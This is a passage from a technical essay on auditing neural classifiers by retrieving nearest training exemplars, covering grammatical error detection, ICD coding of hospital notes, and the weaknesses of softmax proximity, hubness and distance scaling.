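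| FCE | flagged by the model | 31.24 | 20.03 | 28.10 |
| FCE | flagged, and from a sentence with an error | 31.29 | 20.03 | 28.13 |
| FCE and news | flagged by the model | 30.76 | 19.94 | 27.75 |
| FCE and news | flagged, and from a sentence with an error | 65.08 | 17.62 | 42.30 |

Adding the news sentences without using their labels did not help. The model makes the same kind of mistake on stored news sentences as on new ones, so when it wrongly flags a word in a news sentence from the test set, the nearest stored word is likely to be wrongly flagged too. The two predictions agree, and the rule accepts the false alarm. Using the labels prevents this because they mark the stored news sentences as error-free.

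The label requirement did not help without the news sentences either. When the database contains only students' sentences, the exemplar for a wrongly flagged news word must come from a student's sentence, usually one with a real error. F0.5 rose to 42.30 only when the database contained similar sentences and the rule used their labels.

For this to work, the model's vectors for news words had to be close to those for other news words, even though its predictions on news were poor. Schmaltz also concludes that the vectors distinguish the new kind of text from the old. But every news sentence in the database was correct, so the rule could succeed by rejecting any word whose exemplar comes from the news. It would then also reject a real error in a news article. The test could not detect this problem because its news sentences contained no errors.

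Another option is to train the model on the 50,000 news sentences. When Schmaltz did this with the min-max model, F0.5 on the mixed test was 33.25, compared with 42.30 from updating the database. The same training without min-max gave 28.56 and lowered F0.5 on the original test from 44.98 to 39.57. Schmaltz thinks the likely cause is that correct sentences dominated the training data, and acknowledges that giving them less weight might have fixed this. The experiment therefore does not show that updating the database is better than careful retraining, but updating takes much less computation and users can do it without access to the training process.

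The rule can also worsen a model that already makes too few positive predictions. The min-max model trained on news had a recall of only 11.67. With the news sentences in the database and the label requirement, recall fell to 6.39 and F0.5 dropped from 33.25 to 23.31.

In the journal version, Schmaltz repeated the test with other models. For the model trained on word labels, F0.5 on the mixed test was 40.35 without a rule. It rose to 49.57 when the database included news sentences and a rule used the exemplar word's label.

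Schmaltz also tried database updates on film reviews that crowd workers had edited slightly to reverse the opinion, for example by changing "good" to "bad". The task was to find the words that made a review positive. A model trained on unedited reviews had an F0.5 of 11.2 on the edited ones. With edited reviews in the database, it scored 18.3 using labels for whole reviews and 29.1 using labels for individual words. Word labels on unedited reviews alone gave 28.2, so most of the improvement came from the word labels and little from storing edited reviews.

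Schmaltz suggests that users could also update a database by correcting the label of a stored sentence, adding sentences with errors, marking an entry to be ignored, or attaching an explanation that appears whenever the entry is retrieved. The grammar experiments tested only adding correct sentences.

### Distance and explanation

Schmaltz noticed that wrong predictions were, on average, further from their exemplars than correct ones, and suggested not counting predictions beyond a maximum distance. This could help with text that has no good match in the database. In 2021 Schmaltz tried distance limits with a learned nearest-neighbour approximation of the model. On the mixed test set, F0.5 for the version trained on word labels rose from 42.5 to 67.5, but only 9% of the words were close enough to count.

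Although the average distances differ, a smaller distance does not reliably mean that the prediction for a single word is correct. In "There are some informations", the word "are" is also an error, because the correct phrase is "is some information". The model trained on word labels missed it. The nearest training word to this "are", at a distance of 32.7, was the "are" in "there are three things which I would like to tell you", where the plural is correct. The same model correctly flagged "at" in "an answer at this question", although the exemplar was farther away, at 44.0.

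The scale of the distances also differs between models. The two occurrences of "informations" were 34.0 apart in the min-max model and 24.0 apart in the model trained on word labels, so a distance limit chosen for one model would not suit the other.

Schmaltz warns that the decomposition is "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense". Large networks can produce the same outputs with many different parameter settings, so it is hard to attribute a prediction to particular parameters. Retraining on the same data might also produce different word scores.

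The tracing is exact, apart from the bias, but it covers only the last layers. In the invented example, the vector for "informations" contributes 2.4 points to the sentence score. BERT computed that vector from the whole sentence, so part of the 2.4 may be due to "need" or "I", and the decomposition cannot separate these effects. The exemplar vector also represents a word in its context, so a reviewer who sees two matching words cannot tell how much of the match comes from the words and how much from their sentences.

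## Retrieving a true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative, 2020

In the grammar experiments, a word was either an error or not, and one exemplar was enough to check the model's decision. A hospital note can have dozens of codes out of thousands, and a training note that supports one code may be a counterexample for another. Schmaltz and Beam therefore audit each predicted code separately, retrieving the nearest true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative for that code, if the training data contain one of each.

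### Scoring every word for every code

The network uses filters and max-pooling, like the network for grammatical errors, but its input is simpler. Each word has a fixed vector of 100 numbers, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Schmaltz and Beam also tried BERT's vectors, but the results were much worse, almost certainly because hospital shorthand differs so much from the text BERT was trained on. The filters cover one, three, four or five words at a time. The model for the 50 most common codes has 3,100 filters, and the model for all 8,921 codes has 6,200.

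Schmaltz and Beam prepare the notes as Mullenbach and colleagues did, cutting each note after 2,500 words and deleting every token that contains no letter. This removes blood pressures written like "180/110" and most ages and laboratory values from the network's input, which is why the excerpts in the appendix contain phrases such as "year old man". A reviewer who reads only the processed text may miss the number that settled a diagnosis.

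A word's filter values are the same for all codes, but each code has its own weights in the final layer, so the word's score differs from code to code. For example, "intubated" can score high for mechanical ventilation and low for depression. The coders' labels apply only to whole notes, so Schmaltz and Beam use the min-max training from the grammar task, once for each code.

This produces usable scores for words, but it may leave the codes hard to compare with each other. A top word score of 2 for hypertension and 1 for depression would not reliably mean that hypertension is the more likely code, and a coder who works from a short ranked list needs that comparison. Schmaltz and Beam therefore add a second final layer, which scores the note as a whole, and also train the sum of the two scores:

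score of code c = o′_c + s_c

The score of the whole note for code c is o′_c, and s_c is the highest score of any single word for that code. The model assigns the code if o′_c + s_c is above zero, which is the same as a probability above 0.5. If o′_c is 0.9 and s_c is 0.5, the sum is 1.4, so the model assigns the code. The highest-scoring word becomes the query.

### The exemplar vector and the database

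One half of an exemplar vector describes the word and its surroundings. To compute it, Schmaltz and Beam average each filter's values over all the positions at which the filter covers the word. For example, a filter three words wide passing over "past medical history htn high cholesterol" covers "htn" three times, in "medical history htn", "history htn high" and "htn high cholesterol". If its values there are 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0, the average is 1.0. The average includes negative values, as in the grammar experiments.

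The other half describes the whole note, giving each filter's pooled value, which is its highest value anywhere in the note. If the filter in the example peaks at 2.2 elsewhere in the note, it contributes two numbers to the vector for "htn", 1.0 and 2.2. With 3,100 filters, the vector has 6,200 numbers, and in the larger model it has 12,400.

The grammar model did not need the second half, because BERT's vectors already depended on the whole sentence. Here the first half covers at most nine words, since a filter five words wide reaches four words to either side. The second half supplies the wider context, but it also changes what "nearest" means. The squared distance between a query q and a stored vector v is the sum of two squared distances:

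‖q − v‖² = ‖q_word − v_word‖² + ‖q_note − v_note‖²

Suppose one training word is 3 away from the query in the word half and 4 away in the note half, for a total distance of 5. Another training word matches the phrase less well, with a distance of 4, but comes from a more similar note, with a distance of 2. Its total distance is √20, or about 4.5, so it is the nearer exemplar. A reviewer who compares only the highlighted words may find it hard to see why it was chosen.

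Storing a vector for every training word, as in the grammar experiments, could take about 500 gigabytes at four bytes per number, since the 50-code training set has 8,066 notes of up to 2,500 words, or up to about 20 million vectors. For each note, Schmaltz and Beam instead store one vector for each code that the model predicted or the coders recorded, taken at the word with the highest score for that code. If the training notes have about six codes each, as the test notes do, this makes about 48,000 vectors, or 1.2 gigabytes, plus some for wrongly predicted codes.

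The stored word is not always the one a coder would choose. If the model missed a recorded code, the word it scored highest for that code may be unrelated to the condition. For example, if a note mentions hypertension only as "high BP" and the model fails to recognise it, the database might store the vector for "aspirin" instead. The reviewer should therefore treat the highlighted word in a false negative as a place to start reading.

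### Four searches for each predicted code

When the model predicts a code for a new note, the audit computes the query's vector and searches the database by Euclidean distance four times, once for each kind of exemplar. The four results come from four different notes.

| Exemplar | Model predicted the code | Coders recorded it | What a close match tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | yes | yes | The model was right to predict the code for similar text |
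| False negative | no | yes | Coders used the code for similar text, but the model missed it |
| False positive | yes | no | The model made the same prediction for similar text, and the record disagreed |
| True negative | no | no | Similar text went without the code in both the prediction and the record |

A close true positive supports the prediction most directly. A close false positive suggests that the prediction may also be wrong, and its text may reveal the cause of the mistake. For example, the training note might say that the patient's mother had hypertension. The reviewer can then check whether the new note also refers to a relative.

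When the exemplar is a false negative, the coders recorded the code for similar text, so a classical nearest-neighbour method would count it in favour of the prediction. But the model did not predict the code for that text, which suggests that small differences in wording can change its decision. A close false negative may therefore reassure a reviewer that the code applies, but it should worry one who is checking whether the model is dependable here.

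True negatives need the most caution, because the database contains only a restricted sample of them. Neither the model nor the coders assigned the code being checked to a true negative note, so the note has no stored vector for that code. The search has to use the note's vectors for other codes. Suppose a training note without code 401.9 contains the phrase "no history of hypertension". The word "hypertension" in this note would be a good counterexample for a new prediction of 401.9, but it is in the database only if it is the highest-scoring word for another code, such as one for kidney disease. Otherwise the search may return "insulin", stored for diabetes, or a word from another note.

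The nearest vector in a restricted sample can't be closer than the nearest vector in the full set, so the audit can overstate the distance to the closest true negative but not understate it. True positives are also limited to one word per note, but that word is the one most strongly connected to the code. A true positive may therefore be the nearest exemplar only because a closer true negative is missing from the database.

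If the model never correctly predicted a code on the training notes, as can happen with rare codes, that code has no true positive to retrieve. Schmaltz and Beam then enter a very large distance for the missing exemplar, so one of the others is always nearer.

### From four distances to a decision

A distance of 40 means little to a reviewer without something to compare it with. Schmaltz and Beam compare the four distances with each other. If d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ are the distances to the true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative, the normalised proximity of exemplar k is

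p_k = exp(−d_k) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃) + exp(−d₄)]

This is the softmax function applied to the negative distances. The four proximities add up to 1, and each is 0.25 if all the distances are equal. For the invented notes A to D, the calculation is:

| Training note | Outcome | Distance d | exp(−d) | Normalised proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true positive | 1.41 | 0.243 | 0.602 |
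| B | false positive | 2.00 | 0.135 | 0.335 |
| C | false negative | 4.00 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| D | true negative | 5.00 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Note A is the nearest, but the false positive B has a third of the total.

In the real note about the man with the subdural hematoma, the nearest exemplar for "htn" is another "htn", from a training note that lists "htn chol bph" as past medical history. This exemplar is a true positive with a proximity of 0.604. The model also correctly predicted code 272.0, pure hypercholesterolemia, and gave the highest score to "high" in "high cholesterol". The nearest exemplar for "high" is "hypercholesteremia", also a true positive, with a proximity of 0.384. Both notes describe the same condition in different words.

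Schmaltz and Beam then tested three ways of using the exemplars to make an automatic decision. All three apply only to codes the model has already predicted.

The soft combination adds part of the nearest exemplar's score to the query's score:

new score = query's score + p* × exemplar's score

Here p* is the proximity of the nearest exemplar, and the exemplar's score is the model's score for the code on that training note. If the query's score is 1.4 and note A's is 2.0, the new score is 1.4 + 0.602 × 2.0, or about 2.6, and the model keeps the code. If the nearest exemplar were a true negative with a score of −3.0 and the same proximity, the new score would be about −0.4, and the model would drop the code.

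Substitution replaces the query's score with the exemplar's, without weighting it by proximity. The hard rule doesn't use the scores and accepts the code only if the nearest of the four exemplars is a true positive.

The soft combination and substitution compute the new score without using the exemplar's recorded label. A false positive has a positive score because the model predicted the code for that note, so if it is the nearest exemplar, the soft combination raises the new prediction's score and substitution keeps the code. Both methods check whether the model is consistent with its earlier predictions, much like the basic rule in the grammar experiments. Only the hard rule also requires that the earlier prediction was correct.

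### Results on the hospital notes

The 50-code data consist of 8,066 training notes, 1,573 development notes for choosing settings, and 1,729 test notes. Each test note has 1 to 20 of these codes, with an average of 6. The data for all 8,921 codes consist of 47,723 training notes, 1,631 development notes and 3,372 test notes, with up to 65 codes per test note. Of the codes in these test notes, 172 never occur in training, and Schmaltz and Beam count them as missed.

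The micro-averaged results were:

| Codes | Decision | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most common | model alone | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.663 |
| 50 most common | soft combination | 0.769 | 0.575 | 0.658 |
| 50 most common | substitution | 0.777 | 0.548 | 0.643 |
| 50 most common | hard rule | 0.784 | 0.501 | 0.611 |
| All 8,921 | model alone | 0.727 | 0.343 | 0.467 |
| All 8,921 | soft combination | 0.760 | 0.324 | 0.454 |
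| All 8,921 | substitution | 0.777 | 0.294 | 0.426 |
| All 8,921 | hard rule | 0.785 | 0.263 | 0.395 |

Precision rises and recall falls with each step from the model alone to the hard rule. For the 50 codes, the hard rule gains about two points of precision and loses more than eight points of recall. For all codes, it gains about six points of precision and loses eight of recall. F1 falls in every case.

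Substitution raises precision and lowers F1 by only 0.020 for the 50 codes and 0.041 for all codes. The loss is surprisingly small because substitution keeps only the model's initial positive prediction for the new note and takes the score from a different patient's note. The nearest exemplar's prediction is usually in the same direction as the query's, which suggests that the vectors group cases that the model treats alike.

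Readers can also use the table to estimate how reliable predictions were with each kind of nearest exemplar. Substitution keeps a prediction if its nearest exemplar is a true positive or a false positive, since both have positive scores, while the hard rule keeps it only if the exemplar is a true positive. The two therefore differ only on predictions whose nearest exemplar was a false positive.

For every 1,000 recorded codes, the 50-code model made about 766 positive predictions, of which 586 were correct. Substitution kept about 705, with 548 correct, and the hard rule kept about 639, with 501 correct. So about 66 predictions had a false positive as their nearest exemplar, and 47 of these, or 71%, were correct. The same calculation gives the other figures, which are approximate because the published results are rounded:

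| Nearest exemplar | Share of predictions, 50 codes | Correct, 50 codes | Share of predictions, all codes | Correct, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 83% | 78% | 71% | 79% |
| False positive | 9% | 71% | 9% | 71% |
| False negative or true negative | 8% | 63% | 20% | 52% |

Predictions near a true positive were the most reliable, as the method requires. But even in the least reliable group, more than half of the predictions were correct. About two-thirds of the predictions that the hard rule rejected for the 50 codes matched the record, as did 58% of those it rejected for all codes. Deleting every rejected prediction would therefore remove more correct codes than incorrect ones.

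A nearby false positive is a weaker warning than one might expect, possibly because the model also predicted the code for that text, and most of its positive predictions are correct. A nearby false negative or true negative shows that the model's prediction changes within a short distance. The results do not separate these two kinds, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether a false negative should cause more concern than a true negative.

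If a hospital sent a reviewer only the rejected predictions, the reviewer would read 17% of the predictions for the 50 codes and find 23% of the wrong ones, which is not much better than choosing predictions at random. The rule is more useful for all codes, where the reviewer would read 29% and find 44% of the wrong ones. The obvious alternative is to read the predictions with the lowest scores, but Schmaltz and Beam do not report that comparison. In the grammar experiments, a well-chosen threshold did about as well as the exemplar rule.

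The soft combination is more selective. For every 1,000 recorded codes in the test with all codes, it removed about 46 predictions, of which only 19 were correct. It removes a prediction only when the query's own score is low and the nearest exemplar's score is negative. The method left the ranking of the codes almost unchanged. Precision among the five highest-ranked codes went from 0.654 to 0.652 for the 50-code model, and among the eight highest-ranked from 0.697 to 0.696 for all codes.

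The macro-averaged results, in which rare codes count as much as common ones, are less favourable. Across all codes, the hard rule lowered macro precision from 0.062 to 0.055 and macro recall from 0.029 to 0.020. A rare code often has no true positive in the database, and the hard rule then rejects every prediction of it. Schmaltz and Beam consider these values too low to draw conclusions from the differences, and say that none of the models they compare are particularly effective on rare codes.

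The underlying classifier was good for its time on the common codes, with a micro F1 of 0.663. CAML, the attention-based network by Mullenbach and colleagues, scored 0.614, and a variant that also uses the codes' descriptions scored 0.633. On all codes, Schmaltz and Beam call their model competitive because its precision at 8, the measure they tuned it on, was 0.697 to CAML's 0.709. Its micro F1 was clearly lower, at 0.467 to CAML's 0.539. They found training on all codes very sensitive to the settings, and had to start with the 1,000 most frequent codes before adding the rest.

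Schmaltz and Beam intend the audit to organise a person's review rather than to build a better classifier. They expect no large improvement on notes similar to the training data, and they include the automatic rules mainly to test whether the exemplars are informative. A reviewer would check each prediction whose nearest exemplar is not a true positive, or is a true positive with a low proximity, alongside the retrieved text. Requiring a minimum proximity raises precision further but sharply lowers recall.

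Automatic coding has improved since then but still performs poorly on rare codes. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) reached a micro F1 of 0.621 across all MIMIC-III codes but only 0.194 on those with ten or fewer training examples. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues found that no system was best in all conditions, and they still call for expert review of every code.

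### An overdose patient with seven codes

The appendix contains three test notes that Schmaltz and Beam picked at random. Test document 314 describes a woman admitted after an overdose of Depakote, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. The 50-code model predicted four codes for her stay, and the coders had recorded five:

| Code | Predicted | Recorded | Nearest exemplar | Proximity | Hard rule |
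|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.71, mechanical ventilation for less than 96 hours | yes | yes | true positive | 0.391 | keeps |
| 39.95, haemodialysis | yes | yes | true negative | 0.381 | rejects |
| 96.04, insertion of a breathing tube | yes | no | true positive | 0.328 | keeps |
| 311, depressive disorder | yes | no | true positive | 0.374 | keeps |
| 285.9, anaemia | no | yes | none | – | – |
| 276.2, acidosis | no | yes | none | – | – |
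| 305.1, tobacco use disorder | no | yes | none | – | – |

Here the hard rule makes the result worse. Before the rule is applied, two of the four predictions are correct. Afterwards, only one of the remaining three is correct, because the rule removes a correct prediction and keeps both wrong ones.

The rejected code, haemodialysis, is the most informative case. The query is the word "hemodialysis" in a list of procedures at the start of the note. The four exemplars are:

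| Exemplar | Proximity | Text around the retrieved word |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.263 | "invasive procedure leukophareisis cvvh" |
| False negative | 0.150 | "augmented with cvvhd perioperatively" |
| False positive | 0.206 | "decreased mental status after hemodialysis yesterday" |
| True negative | 0.381 | "intubation r ij cvvhd" |

(One caption in the appendix connects the four exemplars with code 311, but the table and the text show that they belong to 39.95.)

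"Cvvh" and "cvvhd" stand for continuous veno-venous hemofiltration and hemodialysis, two ways of cleaning the blood of very ill patients. The retrieved word in the true negative is "ij", probably short for the internal jugular vein, and the database must have stored it for a different code. The next word is "cvvhd", so the note retrieved as a counterexample also lists dialysis as a procedure, although the coders did not record 39.95. In the false negative, they did record 39.95 for a patient on "cvvhd". A reviewer reading these excerpts would probably conclude that the true negative is no reason to reject the code.

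In the false positive, the training patient became confused after dialysis "yesterday" and got worse on the day of presentation, so the dialysis probably took place before the hospital stay. This would explain why the coders left the code out. The new note lists haemodialysis under procedures, which suggests that the hospital performed it during this stay. The exemplar therefore helps the reviewer see that the case depends on when the dialysis took place, even though it counts against the prediction in the calculation.

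Schmaltz and Beam describe this as a relatively rare result and say that it should go to a human annotator, who would see that the proximities are fairly evenly spread. This advice is sound for haemodialysis, but the true positive for code 96.04 has a proximity of only 0.328, and the one for code 311 has 0.374, which is close to the 0.391 for the correct ventilation code, 96.71. Any proximity cut-off that removed code 311 would have come very close to removing code 96.71 too.

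The two wrong codes may not be clinical mistakes. The note lists intubation as a procedure, so the patient did have a breathing tube. Schmaltz and Beam attribute the disagreement over 96.04 to the choice between related codes, since the coders recorded ventilation instead. The note also mentions depression, next to the patient's account of her suicide attempt, but her history includes bipolar disorder, which has its own codes, so a coder may have considered 311 unsuitable. For both codes, the nearest exemplar correctly shows that the training data contains similar text with the same code, but it cannot show that the coders would choose differently this time.

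The matches may also reflect the half of each vector that represents the whole note. The nearest exemplars for 96.04 and 311 come from the same training note, about a man who had attempted suicide. The nearest exemplar for 96.71 comes from a third patient, who had taken an overdose of several drugs. Resemblance between whole notes could be useful for code 311, because depression and suicide attempts often occur together. It is much weaker evidence of whether a coder would list the insertion of a breathing tube separately from ventilation.

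One note can illustrate how the method fails, but not how often. The results on all 1,729 test notes are better evidence of that, and across those notes the hard rule raised precision slightly.

For any note, the audit retrieves exemplars only for codes the model predicts. It therefore produced none for the three missed codes, anaemia, acidosis and tobacco use, and a reviewer relying on it would have had no reason to look for them. The model missed 41% of the recorded codes in the 50-code test and 66% in the test with all codes, so the audit left those out too.

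The searches would also work for codes that the model did not predict, because every note has a highest-scoring word for every code. Auditing every code would mean 50 sets of searches per note in the smaller task and almost 9,000 in the larger one, mostly for codes that plainly do not apply. A hospital could instead audit codes with a probability above 0.2, for example, while still requiring 0.5 to assign them. False negative exemplars would be especially useful here. If the model has left out acidosis, and wrongly did the same in the closest training note, the reviewer has a good reason to check the new note for it.

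## Making distances comparable

If normalised proximity is meaningful, a prediction should be more reliable when its nearest true positive has a higher value. Schmaltz and Beam tested this by adding a condition to the hard rule: the true positive's proximity must exceed a threshold. The micro-averaged results were:

| Threshold | Precision, 50 codes | Recall, 50 codes | Precision, all codes | Recall, all codes |
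|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.784 | 0.501 | 0.785 | 0.263 |
| 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.501 | 0.785 | 0.263 |
| 0.4 | 0.871 | 0.208 | 0.815 | 0.203 |
| 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.018 | 0.885 | 0.071 |

The four proximities add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 0.25 and a threshold of 0.2 changes nothing. Few predictions pass the highest threshold. The 50-code test notes have about 10,400 recorded codes, so a recall of 0.018 means about 190 correct predictions.

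The differences between the rows show roughly how reliable the predictions were at each level:

| Proximity of the nearest exemplar, a true positive | Correct, 50 codes | Correct, all codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.4 | 73% | 70% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 86% | 78% |
| above 0.6 | 98% | 89% |

Reliability rises with proximity for both models. But when the nearest exemplar is a true positive with a proximity below 0.4, it is hardly more reassuring than a false positive, because about 71% of the predictions whose nearest exemplar was a false positive were also correct. For the 50 codes, almost two-thirds of the predictions that the hard rule accepts are in this lowest-proximity group.

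### Four weaknesses of the softmax

The weaknesses below are mathematical consequences of the formula, illustrated with invented distances. They are not experimental findings.

The softmax ignores any amount that all four distances have in common. If the true positive is at a distance of 1 and the other exemplars are at 2, the true positive's proximity is

e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + 3e^(−2)) = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−1)) ≈ 0.475

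If the distances are 101, 102, 102 and 102, every term shrinks by the same factor, e^(−100). This factor cancels out, so the proximity is again 0.475. A note about a COVID-19 patient could therefore be far from every note in a database from 2010 and still look as well supported as an ordinary note.

Multiplying all the distances by the same factor changes the proximity. Doubling them to 2, 4, 4 and 4 raises it from 0.475 to 0.711, although the true positive is still half as far away as the others. Their scale depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the number of filters. Doubling the number of filters, with similar differences on each, multiplies every distance by √2 and raises the proximity from 0.475 to 0.578. A threshold chosen for one model therefore does not carry over to another.

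Schmaltz and Beam's two models differ in this way, with vectors of 6,200 numbers for the 50 codes and 12,400 for all codes. A threshold of 0.6 keeps about 3% of the predictions that the hard rule accepts from the smaller model, and about 24% of those from the larger one. Scale may be part of the reason, but the larger model also has to predict many rare codes, which may lack exemplars.

A missing exemplar is assigned a very large distance, so its term in the formula is practically zero. If the true positive were the only exemplar, its proximity would be 1 however far away it was. This is unlikely in hospital notes, because nearly every code has true negatives, but a rare code can easily lack both false positives and false negatives. With only a true positive at distance 1 and a true negative at distance 2, the proximity is 0.731, compared with 0.475 if there were also a false positive and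 a false negative at distance 2. The first prediction would pass a threshold of 0.6 only because the model has made few mistakes on this code, perhaps because the code rarely appears.

The four exemplars also come from pools of different sizes, and the nearest member of a larger pool tends to be closer to the query. If a pool has n evenly spread points, the number within a distance r of the query is proportional to n × r^m, where m is the intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and it can be much smaller than the length of the vectors. The distance to the nearest point is therefore proportional to n^(−1/m). If m is 10, making a pool 30 times larger multiplies the nearest distance by 30^(−1/10), or about 0.71.

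Suppose a query resembles all four kinds of exemplar equally, and the nearest exemplar of each kind would be at a distance of 4 if the pools were the same size. If the pool of true negatives is 30 times larger, its nearest member is at a distance of about 2.85. The true negative's proximity then rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the true positive's falls to 0.16.

The hospital data contain even larger imbalances. Code 311, depressive disorder, occurs in 493 of the 8,066 training notes for the 50 codes, so it has at most 493 true positives. The other 7,573 notes have about six stored vectors each, or roughly 45,000 in total. Most of these can serve as true negatives, so true negatives outnumber true positives by about 90 to 1. For hypertension, which occurs in 3,233 notes, the ratio is closer to 9 to 1.

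A proximity threshold may favour common codes. In the three notes in Schmaltz and Beam's appendix, the model makes 11 predictions, and only three have a nearest true positive with a proximity above 0.4. All three are for hypertension or atrial fibrillation, the two most frequent codes in the sample. Eleven predictions are too few to establish this, and clinicians may also describe these two conditions more uniformly than others.

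### Distance concentration and hubs

Long vectors make raw distances hard to interpret even before the softmax. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) discusses distance concentration, the tendency of all distances between points to become almost equal as dimensions are added. If the numbers in the vectors are independent, the average distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread stays about the same. For standard normal numbers, the average distance between two points is about 2.3 with 3 dimensions and about 111 with 6,200, but the standard deviation is close to 1 in both cases.

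The softmax depends only on the differences between distances, so it treats a gap of 1 the same in both cases. At an average distance of 111, that gap is less than 1% and could easily be due to chance. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) adds that a little noise can then change which points are closest. The effect should be weaker for real exemplar vectors, because many filters respond to related patterns and their values are not independent.

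High dimensions also produce hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović and colleagues count how often each point appears in the other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if some points appear very often, others must appear rarely or never. The researchers measure this imbalance by the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 random points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100, where some points appeared in hundreds of lists.

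Hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is, on average, closer to the other points than a point farther out is. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data this difference grows with the number of dimensions. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres. Across 50 real datasets, hubness correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions and at 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, so a long vector is a problem mainly if its numbers vary independently.

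Hubs also occur in the vectors of modern neural networks. *GICDM* (2026) examined several image encoders and found the least hubness with DINOv2 on the ImageNet photographs. Even there, the 1% of images that appeared most often in lists of five nearest neighbours appeared more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% never appeared.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports a more extreme result for text. In a search of 100,000 passages with 6,980 queries, 97.45% of the passages never appeared among the ten nearest to any query when a single position in the network's output represented the whole passage. The 6,980 lists of ten could contain at most 69,800 different passages, and if the lists were random, about half of the 100,000 passages would never appear. The actual lists contained only about 2,550 different passages, each appearing 27 times on average.

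A hub among the false positives would be the nearest false positive for many unrelated queries and could make the hard rule reject good predictions, while a hub among the true positives could make it accept bad ones. An auditor can look for hubs by running the audit on many notes and counting how often each exemplar appears. Repeats within one note are weak evidence of a hub because the queries share the half of the vector that represents the whole note. In Schmaltz and Beam's third test note, for example, one training note supplies both the nearest true positive for hypertension and the nearest false positive for long-term use of anticoagulants.

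Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubs do not occur when a neighbour is defined as any point within a fixed distance. Such a search can return no neighbours, which would be the right result for the COVID-19 note. But the auditor would have to choose a distance limit, which requires a stable scale for the distances.

### Scaling vectors to unit length

The simplest way to stabilise the scale is to divide every vector by its own length, so that only its direction matters. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use this to detect unfamiliar images. If φ(x) is the network's vector for image x, they compute

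z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖ and r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest training vector after the same scaling. An image counts as unfamiliar if r_k exceeds a cut-off, which they set so that the method accepts 95% of familiar images.

Sun and colleagues report that scaling lowered the acceptance rate for unfamiliar images on ImageNet by 61.05%, to 38.47%, which implies that without scaling the method accepted almost all of them. They attribute this to the lengths of the vectors. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in nearly the same direction.

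For example, the vectors (6, 8) and (8, 6) point in similar directions and are 2.83 apart. The shorter vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are at right angles but 1.41 apart. After scaling every vector to length 1, the first distance falls to 0.28 and the second remains 1.41, so the pair with similar directions is now the closer one.

Scaling vectors to unit length solves part of the scale problem, since multiplying all of a model's activations by a constant no longer has any effect. But the scaled distances are too small for the 2020 formula. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the highest possible proximity with four exemplars is 1 / (1 + 3e^(−2)), or about 0.711, and ordinary cases would be much closer to 0.25. The auditor would have to multiply the distances by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before applying the softmax.

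The softmax would still ignore any distance common to all four exemplars, so a distant query needs a separate check on the distance itself. For this check, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes each reference vector's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of these distances, such as 5%, lies above it.

Scaling does not fix missing exemplars or unequal pools, and it rarely removes hubs. Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs disappeared when they compared random, normally distributed vectors by angle, but they do not expect this to happen in most practical settings.

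### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance gives every number in the vector the same weight. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the data vary in each direction. For a query q and a class with mean μ, it is

d_M = √[(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose that two independent numbers have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A difference of 10 on the first is then one standard deviation, while a difference of 3 on the second is three. Euclidean distance would treat the first difference as the larger, and Mahalanobis distance the second.

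Sun and colleagues compared their method with detectors based on Mahalanobis distance. The figures are the percentages of unfamiliar images that each method accepted, so lower is better:

| Training images | Type of training | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 16.52 | 11.07 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 87.43 | 54.68 |
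| ImageNet | contrastive | 63.24 | 38.47 |

Contrastive training pulls together the vectors of images in the same class. Nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis distance on average in every row, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five test collections averaged in the first row. On ImageNet with ordinary training, ODIN, a method that uses the network's output scores, accepted 56.48% of the unfamiliar images, almost the same share as nearest neighbours. So on ImageNet, distances clearly help only if training has produced compact classes.

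Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of Mahalanobis distance to its assumption that each class forms a multivariate normal distribution, and their vectors failed a statistical test of normality. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scaled vectors to unit length before computing the distance, which brought them closer to a normal distribution and weakened the influence of their original length. With this change, Mahalanobis distance outperformed both nearest neighbours and cosine similarity in every case the study considered.

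A class mean doesn't correspond to any training note, so a distance to it gives a reviewer nothing to read. An audit would have to replace the mean μ with a stored vector v and use the covariance matrix Σ only to weight the differences. Σ is also hard to estimate, because for vectors of 6,200 numbers it contains about 19 million different values. Estimating a separate matrix for the true positives of code 311 would be impossible without simplifying it, because at most 493 vectors are available, too few to determine variation in 6,200 directions.

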